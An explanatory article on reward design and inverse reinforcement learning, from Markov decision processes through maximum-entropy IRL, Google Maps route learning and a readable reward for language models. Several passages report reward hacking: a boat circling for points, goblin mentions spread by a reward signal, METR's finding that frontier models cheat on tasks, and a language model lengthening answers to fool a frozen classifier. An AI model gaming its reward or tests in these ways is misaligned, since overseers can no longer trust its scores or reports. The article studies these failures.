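# Learning rewards instead of writing them: inverse reinforcement learning, reward prediction and the limits of a scalar objective

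## Why a reward function is hard to write down

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robots and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. In every case somebody has to supply the reward function, which is the rule that turns events into rewards.

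Reinforcement learning textbooks mostly take the reward function as given. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found that the standard one, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, has only four paragraphs on designing a reward function from scratch. In practice, people have to write the function themselves, and they often end up rewarding something other than what they wanted. This has led researchers to look for ways to learn the reward instead. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Other methods train a model to predict the reward, either from human judgements or as part of a learned simulator of the world.

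### An automated taxi as a decision process

Suppose a company wants to train an automated taxi that must weigh safety, punctuality and energy use. The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process, which Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write as a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, D_0, r\rangle$:

- $S$ is the set of states. A state of the taxi includes its position and speed, the traffic around it, the battery charge and the time left until the passenger is due.
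- $A$ is the set of actions, such as steering, braking and accelerating.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the transition function: the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Braking on a wet road may or may not stop the car in time.
- $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to each such step.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count.
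- $D_0$ is the distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means that the odds of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, here one ride, and the return of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Even with $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, a crash ten minutes away counts for only about a quarter of one percent as much as a crash now. Knox and colleagues leave out discounting when they analyse driving, since a ride has a natural end.

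The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. Reward and value often differ. For example, a motorway slip road uses energy and earns nothing by itself, but it has a high value if it gets the passenger there on time. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among the practical pitfalls of the basic methods. As discussed below, people who design rewards professionally also confuse the two.

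The company's reward function gives the taxi 1 point for each kilometre it moves nearer the destination and subtracts 1 for each kilometre it moves further away. It also subtracts 1 point per kilowatt-hour used, 1 point per minute late on arrival, and $C$ points for a crash. A punctual ten-kilometre ride that uses two kilowatt-hours has a return of 8.

### Three difficulties

Discussions of such formulas often confuse three problems. Specification means choosing the right terms and numbers, including the value of $C$, and checking whether the formula omits the cyclist or the passenger's motion sickness. Learning means inferring those numbers from evidence, such as recordings of good drivers. Form concerns whether one number per step can express the goal at all. A passenger may mind the second hard brake of a ride far more than the first, but a reward that depends only on the present state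 and action cannot penalize the second brake more for being second unless the state includes a count of hard brakes.

IRL and reward models trained on human judgements replace specification with learning, so an algorithm has to recover $C$ instead of a person writing it down. In the university lecture *Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) define the IRL problem as taking an environment and some behaviour and outputting a reward function that explains the behaviour. Reward predictors inside learned simulators usually don't remove the need for specification, because they forecast a reward that somebody has already defined. Another family of methods keeps the agent uncertain about the reward and treats the written function as evidence about the goal, which makes specification partly a learning problem.

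None of this changes the form of the reward if the result is still a single number. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore separates methods that give the learner several reward components from methods that learn a reward. The best-known claim about form is Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising a sum of scalar rewards can express any goal. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) points out that the hypothesis does not solve the practical problem of designing the reward.

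### A boat and some goblins

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes the example people in the field still cite first. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

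The learning algorithm had worked correctly. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a bonus on the way to a distant goal that makes the goal easier to learn, and shaping can change which policy is optimal. Abel and Herrmann cite a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) that a bonus preserves the optimal policy if and only if it can be written as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Without discounting, such bonuses cancel around any closed loop, so a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing from them, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points on every lap. The taxi's reward would have the same flaw if its programmers forgot to subtract points for driving away from the destination. Each kilometre forward and back would then earn 0.6 points after the deduction for energy, and the taxi could keep collecting points by driving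 up and down one street.

In a more recent case, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company's language models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin". The company had trained this personality with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them.

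Mentions of goblins also grew outside the Nerdy setting during training, at nearly the same relative rate, although the reward applied only inside it. OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning does not confine a rewarded habit to the setting that produced it, and that the models' own outputs then fed into later training data. The company removed the reward signal and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. This failure was harmless, but in one respect it was more worrying than the boat, because it was harder to notice. Anyone watching the boat could see that it was not racing, while the goblins did not lower any test score and were noticed by people reading the outputs.

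### How often experts get it wrong

Cases like these show that specification can fail, but not how often it does. To look for a base rate, Knox and colleagues collected 19 publications on automated driving. They studied ten closely and could calculate returns for nine. They then compared an imaginary ride in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the ride with the crash the higher return.

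This happens easily in the taxi example. Staying parked earns 0, because the formula penalizes lateness only on arrival and a taxi that never sets out is never late, which is a separate flaw. A crash halfway earns 5 points for progress, minus 1 for energy and minus the crash penalty $C$. With $C = 3$, crashing returns +1, which is better than staying parked, even though a penalty of 3 looks large next to less than a point per kilometre.

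With $C = 100$ the order comes out right, but Knox and colleagues have a stricter test. They ask at what risk of crashing the function rates driving and staying parked as equally good, which means solving for the probability $p$ of a safe arrival:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

For the taxi this is $0 = 8p - 96(1-p)$, so $p = 12/13$. The reward function favours driving as long as the taxi completes more than twelve rides for every crash, or crashes less than once per 125 kilometres. To require a million kilometres between crashes, $C$ would have to be 800,000, which few people would choose by instinct.

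Nor did the researchers in the sample. None of the nine functions required safer driving than a rough estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the most cautious would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

One reasonable objection is that a huge crash penalty may teach an agent that has just started learning never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a competent policy or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true weight. That seems right to the extent that designers keep the true reward separate from the training aid, but none of the eight closely studied papers with clear shaping rewards explicitly separated the two.

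All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the weights. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards. It found only the manual checks that Knox and colleagues had proposed, and described some of them as impractical in complex traffic.

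Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. To measure the effects of this method, they gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to work on a toy problem. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, it becomes thirsty again at random, and the aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

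A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise was correct, and any of the algorithms on offer could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added shaping, and 53 percent submitted a function whose optimal policy failed the task in at least one layout of the grid. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and gave it 1, then gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The optimal policy under those numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 a step. Like this participant, 83 percent ranked states by how good they seemed, and only 30 percent remarked that rewards accumulate. Participants were again confusing reward with value, because they wrote down how good it was to be in a state and the algorithm added up those numbers over time.

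Trial and error also fitted the reward functions to the learning algorithm they were tested with. Of the 22 participants who tried several functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that did much better with some standard algorithm. In a larger computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by the performance they led to, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). The study of participants used one toy task and 30 people, nearly all of them students, so it can't settle how professionals fare on real systems. But the toy task had a known right answer to check against, which a taxi company doesn't have.

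*RDA* (2026) gives a formula that makes both troubles visible. It defines the best reward function as

$$R^\star \in \arg\max_R \; S\big(L(E,R),\, I\big)$$

where $L$ is the learning algorithm, $E$ the environment, $I$ the instruction, and $S$ a score for how well the resulting behaviour fits the instruction. Because $L$ sits inside the formula, a change of learner can change the answer. And somebody needs $S$, a way to tell good behaviour from bad, before the search can start.

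That second requirement remains even when a language model designs the reward. Language models can now write reward code, train a policy on it, and revise the code in a loop. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes the results as typically far better than human-written rewards. Two of the researchers then watched the trained robots. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward rather than in the training. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch while at one point pressing on the arm with over three kilonewtons, enough to cause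 severe pain. The study was small, with only two raters, but a larger one isn't needed to show that this behavior is unacceptable.

### Four things called reward

Researchers use the word "reward" for at least four things, and many disagreements dissolve once it is clear which one they mean.

The designer's goal is the ride the company actually wants, all things considered. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write it as $r^\star$, a true objective that nobody observes directly. The coded function is what the designer writes down to stand in for that goal, such as the taxi's formula with $C = 100$. In software engineering, this function is often a set of hidden tests, and passing them only approximates a correct fix (*Coding or Cheating?*, 2026). Wang and colleagues call a stand-in misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently than $r^\star$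 would.

The signal received is the reward that reaches the learner at each step. It may include shaping bonuses on top of the coded function, and it may be wrong even when the code is right, for instance if the taxi's crash sensor fails. A test score after training is not such a signal. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that models that cheat on METR's tasks receive no reward for their scores there, so the cheating is evidence of what earned reward in training.

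The last is the learned prediction, the output of a model trained on passengers' ratings or past rewards to estimate what a new ride would get. It can be accurate about the ratings and still wrong about the goal, if passengers rate a fast ride highly because they never saw the cyclist. Once a company trains its taxi on this prediction, the prediction replaces the coded function, and the policy will shift towards whatever the model overrates, a problem known as overoptimisation.

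## Inferring the reward from behaviour

Most people who couldn't write a reward function for driving can still drive. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore infers a reward function from recordings of a competent person, called the expert. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán, who asked in 1964 when a given control system counts as optimal. Russell brought the problem into machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

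### Why infer a reward instead of copying the driver

Russell's interest in IRL was partly scientific. According to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, he suggested that it could supply computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the engineering argument. They list some of the things a driver trades off, such as following distance, pedestrians, speed and a slight preference for the middle lane, and admit that, although they drive competently, they could not confidently assign weights to them. People also teach driving by demonstrating it rather than by specifying a reward function.

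A company with recordings of good drivers could also train its taxi to copy them directly, by learning which action the drivers took in each situation. Ng and Russell's reason for inferring a reward instead, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

If a taxi learns on dry roads to start braking 30 metres before a junction, that policy causes crashes on ice. A reward that penalizes crashes and lateness is still correct on ice, and the taxi can use it to work out a new braking distance. Direct copying also compounds mistakes, because a small slip takes the learner into a situation the expert never demonstrated, where another slip is more likely. Barnes and colleagues note that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

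Rewards are more compact than policies, which is easiest to see when one system has to serve many destinations. A table of rewards for a road network needs one entry per state and action, plus a fixed adjustment at the destination. A table of policies needs one entry per state, action and destination. On a network of 200 million states, where any state can be a destination, the policy table is 200 million times larger.

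These arguments concern the expert's true reward, though. A different reward that fits the recordings may be just as compact but fail as soon as the road changes. Many rewards fit any set of recordings, so each of the main IRL methods needs a way to choose among them.

### The optimality condition

Ng and Russell started with the easiest case, in which the learner knows the transition probabilities and the expert's entire policy, and the expert never makes a mistake. They relabelled the actions so that $a_1$ is always the expert's choice. If $R$ is the vector of rewards, one per state, and $P_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, then the values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1}V$, which rearranges to $V = (I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$.

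The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to better next states. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, writes this as $P_{a_1}V \succeq P_aV$ for every action $a$. The reward of the present state drops out because the agent collects it whatever it does next. Substituting for $V$ turns this into the test on the rewards that Ng and Russell derived:

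$$P_{a_1}(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \;\succeq\; P_a(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \quad \text{for every } a \neq a_1$$

This is a list of linear inequalities in $R$, one for each state and each alternative action.

Suppose a taxi driver between fares chooses each minute whether to spend the next one at the station or cruising the streets, and always chooses the station. With these two states, the condition reduces to $R(\text{station}) \geq R(\text{cruising})$. This seems right, but it constrains the rewards very little. Rewards of 5 and 4 satisfy it, as do 1,000 and −1,000, or 0 and 0. The all-zero reward satisfies the condition for every policy in every environment, because an agent that gets zero reward everywhere can't do better by changing its behaviour.

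To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell added two preferences. They wanted the expert's action to beat the next best by as much as possible, and they wanted the rewards to be small and mostly zero. Together these give a linear programme, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently:

$$\max_R \; \sum_s \min_{a\neq a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big]_s \; - \; \lambda \lVert R\rVert_1$$

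The optimality condition still applies, and no reward may exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value. Without this bound, multiplying every reward by ever larger numbers could widen the gap indefinitely.

For the taxi driver, the sum is $2\,(R(\text{station}) - R(\text{cruising}))$. If the penalty $\lambda$ is below 2, the programme returns $R_{\max}$ for the station and $-R_{\max}$ for cruising. If $\lambda$ is above 2, it returns zero for both. The driver's behaviour determines which place gets the higher reward, but the values depend on $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$, which the researcher chooses. The Gradient reasonably calls the two preferences intuitive, but they apply to reward functions in general and are not evidence about this driver.

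### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to get good behaviour without settling which reward is the true one. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w\cdot\phi(s)$. The features $\phi$ might record whether the car has just hit something and which lane it is in, and the weights $w$ are unknown. For any policy $\pi$, define its feature expectations as the discounted total of each feature that it produces on average:

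$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big]$$

The expected return of the policy is then simply $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$. If a learned policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, then for any weights of length at most 1

$$|w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \;\leq\; \lVert\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\rVert \;\leq\; \epsilon$$

In other words, a taxi that collides as rarely as the expert and spends as much time in each lane earns nearly the same return as the expert, whatever the expert's weights were. The algorithm finds such a taxi as follows:

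1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\epsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse step because it infers a reward under which the expert scores well and the other policies score badly. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds. It produces a set of policies, and a designer can either pick one by hand or mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each ride.

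The researchers tested the method in a motorway simulator with 15 features. One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" one that hit as many other cars as possible. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers then chose a policy by looking at the results. Judged by eye, the chosen policies reproduced every style. The weights mostly made sense too, with collisions weighted at −0.08 for the nice driver and +0.23 for the nasty one.

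In the fifth style, the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into any that were there. The learned policy copied this well, but its reward got a motive slightly wrong. It put a weight of 0.81 on the middle lane and a small positive weight of 0.009 on collisions, which the driver wasn't seeking. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

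They also prove a bound on how many demonstrations are enough. With $k$ features and a permitted failure probability $\delta$, it is

$$m \geq \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

For 15 features, an error of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5 percent chance of failure, the bound comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. In the simulator, one per style was enough. So the bound is very cautious, and the practical case for the method rests on experiments. In one, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the algorithm approached the expert's performance with far fewer demonstrations than direct copying needed, because it had to learn only 64 weights, while direct copying required a demonstration of the right move in each of the 16,384 cells.

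The guarantee depends on the features capturing the true reward. If no combination of them does, the learner can fall short of the expert in proportion to what is missing. A self-driving taxi whose features omit cyclists may learn nothing about them from a driver who is careful around them. A person still has to choose the features, but no longer has to set their weights.

To judge an inferred reward, Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the learned policy with the expert's by their value under the true reward. They explain that comparing the learned rewards directly with the true ones is misleading, since doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy. Counting the states in which the two policies differ is also misleading, because one wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task. The comparison they recommend requires knowing the true reward, so it works for testing an algorithm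 on invented problems but not on real ones.

### A driver who isn't consistent

Real drivers don't always make the same choice. Suppose a driver can get to work by route A, which takes 20 minutes and has a toll of 3, or route B, which takes 30 minutes and is free. The driver picks A on 73 percent of mornings. An optimal driver would always pick the better route. If the routes were equally good, any split would be optimal, so optimality wouldn't explain why the driver picks A 73 percent of the time.

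IRL therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how choices depend on reward. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, which says that the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Let the reward of a route be $-w_{\text{time}}\cdot\text{minutes} - w_{\text{toll}}\cdot\text{toll}$. Then

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \exp(10\,w_{\text{time}} - 3\,w_{\text{toll}})$$

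The driver's odds are 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7, so $10\,w_{\text{time}} - 3\,w_{\text{toll}} \approx 1$. That is one equation with two unknowns. The weights (0.1, 0) satisfy it and describe a driver who doesn't mind paying. The weights (0.4, 1) also satisfy it and describe a driver who dislikes tolls but dislikes delay enough to pay anyway.

As long as nothing changes, it doesn't matter which set of weights is right. But if the city raises the toll to 10, the first driver still takes route A on 73 percent of mornings, while for the second the difference in reward becomes $4 - 10 = -6$ and the share drops to about a quarter of one percent. Observing more mornings at the original toll would not have revealed this difference, because both sets of weights predict the same behaviour at that toll.

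A different choice can distinguish the two sets of weights. If the driver chooses between a 25-minute route with a toll of 1 and a 30-minute route with no toll, the difference in reward is $5\,w_{\text{time}} - w_{\text{toll}}$. Under (0.1, 0) the difference is 0.5, and the driver should take the toll road 62 percent of the time. Under (0.4, 1) it is 1, and the figure is 73 percent again. It would take about 200 mornings to tell these rates apart with a 5 percent chance of error either way.

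The accuracy of the inferred weights depends on the behavioural model. A driver with weights of (0.8, 2) behaves exactly like one with weights of (0.4, 1) who chooses twice as sharply. If people don't choose as the Boltzmann model assumes, the inferred weights may be wrong however much data there is.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this kind of choice from two options to every possible path through a road network. They started from a weakness in Abbeel and Ng's method. Many different mixtures of policies produce the same feature totals, and nothing in the method says which to prefer. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probability distribution over paths with the greatest entropy, which is the one that commits itself to nothing beyond the observed totals. When actions have certain outcomes, as on a road map, it has the form

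$$P(\zeta\mid\theta) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $\zeta$ is a path, $f_\zeta$ is the vector of its feature totals, $\theta$ is the vector of weights, and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward.

Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded paths most probable. Taking the log-likelihood $L$ as an average over the recordings, its gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights, is

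$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)\,f_\zeta$$

The gradient is the expert's average feature totals, $\tilde f$, minus the expected totals under the current model. If the expert drives more motorway miles than the model predicts, the reward for motorway miles goes up. When the two sides match, the gradient is zero and fitting stops. There are too many paths to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to calculate the expected number of visits to each road.

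In the toll example, the driver's mornings average 22.7 minutes and 2.19 in tolls. A model with both weights at zero splits its mornings evenly between the paths, averaging 25 minutes and 1.5 in tolls. The driver spends less time than the model, so the gradient raises $w_{\text{time}}$, but pays more in tolls, so the gradient pushes $w_{\text{toll}}$ below zero. Plain gradient ascent from zero ends at roughly (0.09, −0.03), which describes a driver who slightly enjoys paying tolls. These weights also predict 73 percent. Maximum entropy determines the probabilities of the paths, but it doesn't determine the weights when several sets give the same probabilities.

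Ziebart and colleagues applied their model to 12 weeks of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who drove more than 100,000 miles on a map of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips, then used it to predict the routes of 7,403 others from their start and end points. The predicted route covered at least 90 percent of the driver's actual route in 53 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when they simply predicted the fastest route. Travel time alone therefore explains much of the drivers' route choice, and using the learned preferences raises the share of routes predicted this closely by ten percentage points.

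Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, handles the ambiguity by assigning a prior probability to each reward function and updating it with the expert's choices. After the first pair of routes, the plausible weights would form a ridge along the line $w_{\text{time}} = 0.1 + 0.3\,w_{\text{toll}}$, and the prior would determine which part of the ridge is most likely. Unlike a single answer, this lets readers see how much the data left open.

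The original version applies the Boltzmann rule to each turn instead of each whole path. Ziebart and colleagues object with an example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first road and split later. The turn-by-turn model gives the shared road a probability of one half and then divides that half equally, so the three routes get 50, 25 and 25 percent. The percentages change on the way back because the roads split at different points. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third in both directions. On the Pittsburgh trips, the turn-by-turn model reached 50 percent, slightly below the maximum-entropy model's 53 percent.

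Economists had meanwhile reached the same mathematics from a different starting point. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that maximum-entropy IRL, in the form that adds a bonus for randomness at each step, is equivalent to the dynamic discrete choice models that economists use to study decisions such as accepting a job. In the economists' models, the driver always picks the best option but has private reasons that vary from day to day, such as wanting to pass a bakery, whereas the driver in IRL has no such reasons and chooses partly at random. With suitable scaling, the two drivers produce identical data. If a driver takes the toll road 73 percent of the time, we therefore can't tell from the data whether the other 27 percent of choices were mistakes, which we would need to know to build a machine that does what the driver wanted rather than what the driver did.

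### A classifier as the source of reward

Most of these algorithms have to solve a full planning problem each time they adjust the weights. That is manageable on a road map but expensive for a robot with cameras or for a language model. Adversarial methods instead train the reward and the policy together, each against the other. Barnes and colleagues point out that the classic algorithms already have this structure:

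$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \; J(\pi_E, r_\theta) - J(\pi, r_\theta)$$

$J$ is the expected return, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\pi$ is the learner's. The reward player looks for a reward $r_\theta$ that gives the expert a higher expected return than the learner, and the learner then tries to eliminate the difference.

In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the reward comes from a classifier called a discriminator, which estimates the probability $D$ that a sample of behaviour came from the expert. The learner's reward is often $\log D$, so it earns more by producing behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The two take turns training, the discriminator on the learner's latest behaviour and the learner on the discriminator's latest scores.

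If a behaviour is four times as common from the expert as from the learner, an ideal discriminator gives it $D = 0.8$ and a reward of −0.22. If it is four times as common from the learner, $D = 0.2$ and the reward is −1.61. The learner therefore shifts towards what the expert does more often. But once the two behave identically, $D$ is one half everywhere and every action gets the same reward. The discriminator is therefore useful during training, but afterwards it no longer shows what the expert wanted. Fu and colleagues tried to fix this in 2017 with adversarial IRL, which builds the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator so that the remaining part can serve as a reward after training.

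### Two hundred million road segments

Barnes and colleagues applied IRL at a much larger scale in Google Maps. Their road network has about 200 million states, and their demonstrations are trips that users took while navigating with the app. They used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, all collected over two weeks. Because the problem didn't fit on one computer, they divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. Training took 1.4 GPU-years.

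The team compared the learned reward with a baseline that minimizes predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the user's route exactly. With the learned reward, exact matches rose from about 43 to 50 percent for cars worldwide, a relative gain of 15.9 percent. For two-wheelers such as mopeds in nine test cities, they rose from about 45 to 56 percent, a relative gain of 24.1 percent.

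The choice of IRL algorithm mattered much less. The best method, receding horizon inverse planning, accounts for all paths over a fixed number of steps and assumes the driver takes the single best path from there. It reduces to maximum margin planning, an older method, with zero steps, to Bayesian IRL with one step, and to maximum entropy IRL with unlimited steps. Ten steps worked best and trained 70 percent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suspect that this is closer to how people plan, considering the next few junctions carefully and the rest roughly. That is plausible, but the method was only 0.4 percent more accurate than the next-best IRL method for cars and 0.2 percent for two-wheelers, so the route-matching results are weak evidence for their explanation.

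For cars in the nine test cities, the hand-tuned formula matched 42.7 percent of routes. An IRL reward that weighted general road features matched 45.5 percent, and also giving each road segment its own adjustable number raised this to 49.3 percent. Adding a neural network raised it to 50.3 percent. The full model had 360 million parameters, nearly all of them for individual segments.

One of those segments is in Nottingham. The map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed, and the old formula sent drivers down a long, narrow detour. The model learned to cancel the penalty on that segment. This helps drivers there, but it corrects the map rather than capturing a preference of drivers. The correction is also specific to that segment, so it can't carry over to a new road. The learned reward does transfer between destinations, so Google can compute it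 once and use it to search quickly for a route for each request. However, models for one region did worse in others.

The users who provided the demonstrations were navigating with the app, so many were presumably following a route that Google had suggested. An exact match may therefore partly mean that the new model reproduces the old model's suggestion. Barnes and colleagues don't separate this effect from a match with users' real preferences, though they acknowledge that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect those preferences.

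### Demonstrations for language models

For a language model, a demonstration is a good answer to a prompt. Supervised fine-tuning is the standard way to use one. It trains the model to copy the answer word by word, but produces no reward that could score new answers. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) describes several attempts to recover such a reward. Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) studied scalable IRL as an alternative to word-by-word copying. Sun and van der Schaar (2024) trained a fixed discriminator to tell a fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, and used its scores to pick the best of several answers. Joselowitz and colleagues (2024) applied IRL to models that had already learned from human feedback and recovered a reward from them. RARO (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a model together with a critic that compares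 the model's answers with an expert's, for tasks that have no automatic checker.

These methods mostly use neural networks as rewards, and it is hard to tell what makes such a network score an answer highly. Wiliński and colleagues designed PARED to learn a reward that people could inspect. It reduces each answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the answer's length, and the shares of several topics. A logistic classifier then learns to separate expert answers from the model's own, using those numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. It has 44 coefficients, each for a named term. The reward is $\log D$, as in other adversarial methods, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. PARED also retrains the classifier periodically on the model's recent answers.

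The main experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, and 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children, with a separate reward for each audience. A judge model then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original. PARED had three rivals. The first was supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, here with the expert's as the better one and the model's own as the worse. The "direct reward" simply maximizes the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. The win rates, leaving out ties, were:

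| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | – |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED did worse than copying when used alone, but it helped when used after copying, which suggests that the demonstrations held something that word-by-word training had missed. PARED and the direct reward had the same two scores available, helpfulness and harmlessness. Pushing these scores as high as possible made the fine-tuned model worse, while learning how the experts' answers combined them made it better.

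That result did not hold on a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where the direct reward reached 75.9 percent after fine-tuning and PARED only 61.8. PARED's lead over DPO on Qwen is also modest, and the confidence intervals, which don't account for variation between training runs, overlap slightly. Despite the title, GPT-5.1 rather than human experts wrote the demonstrations for this experiment, and a single language model judged the answers. The study shows that one model can learn from another's answers through a readable reward. This has yet to be tested with human experts, who are less uniform and more expensive.

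The readable coefficients helped explain what happened when the reward went wrong. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues trained the classifier once and then froze it. Because expert answers tended to be longer, the classifier gave length a positive coefficient for both audiences. Leaving aside how length interacts with the other features, an answer for adults of 1,480 tokens (word fragments) had roughly ten times the odds of being classified as an expert's as one of 574 tokens. The model learned to exploit this, and its average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532.

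By then the classifier scored the model's answers above the expert's in about 92 percent of comparisons, but the model's win rate with the judge was 58.1 percent, far below the 79.0 percent of supervised fine-tuning alone. This overoptimisation is unusually easy to diagnose because the faulty coefficient is labelled "length". When the researchers kept retraining the classifier, it soon stopped scoring long answers as expert-like, and answer length stayed near 648 tokens. The 85.8 percent result came from this run.

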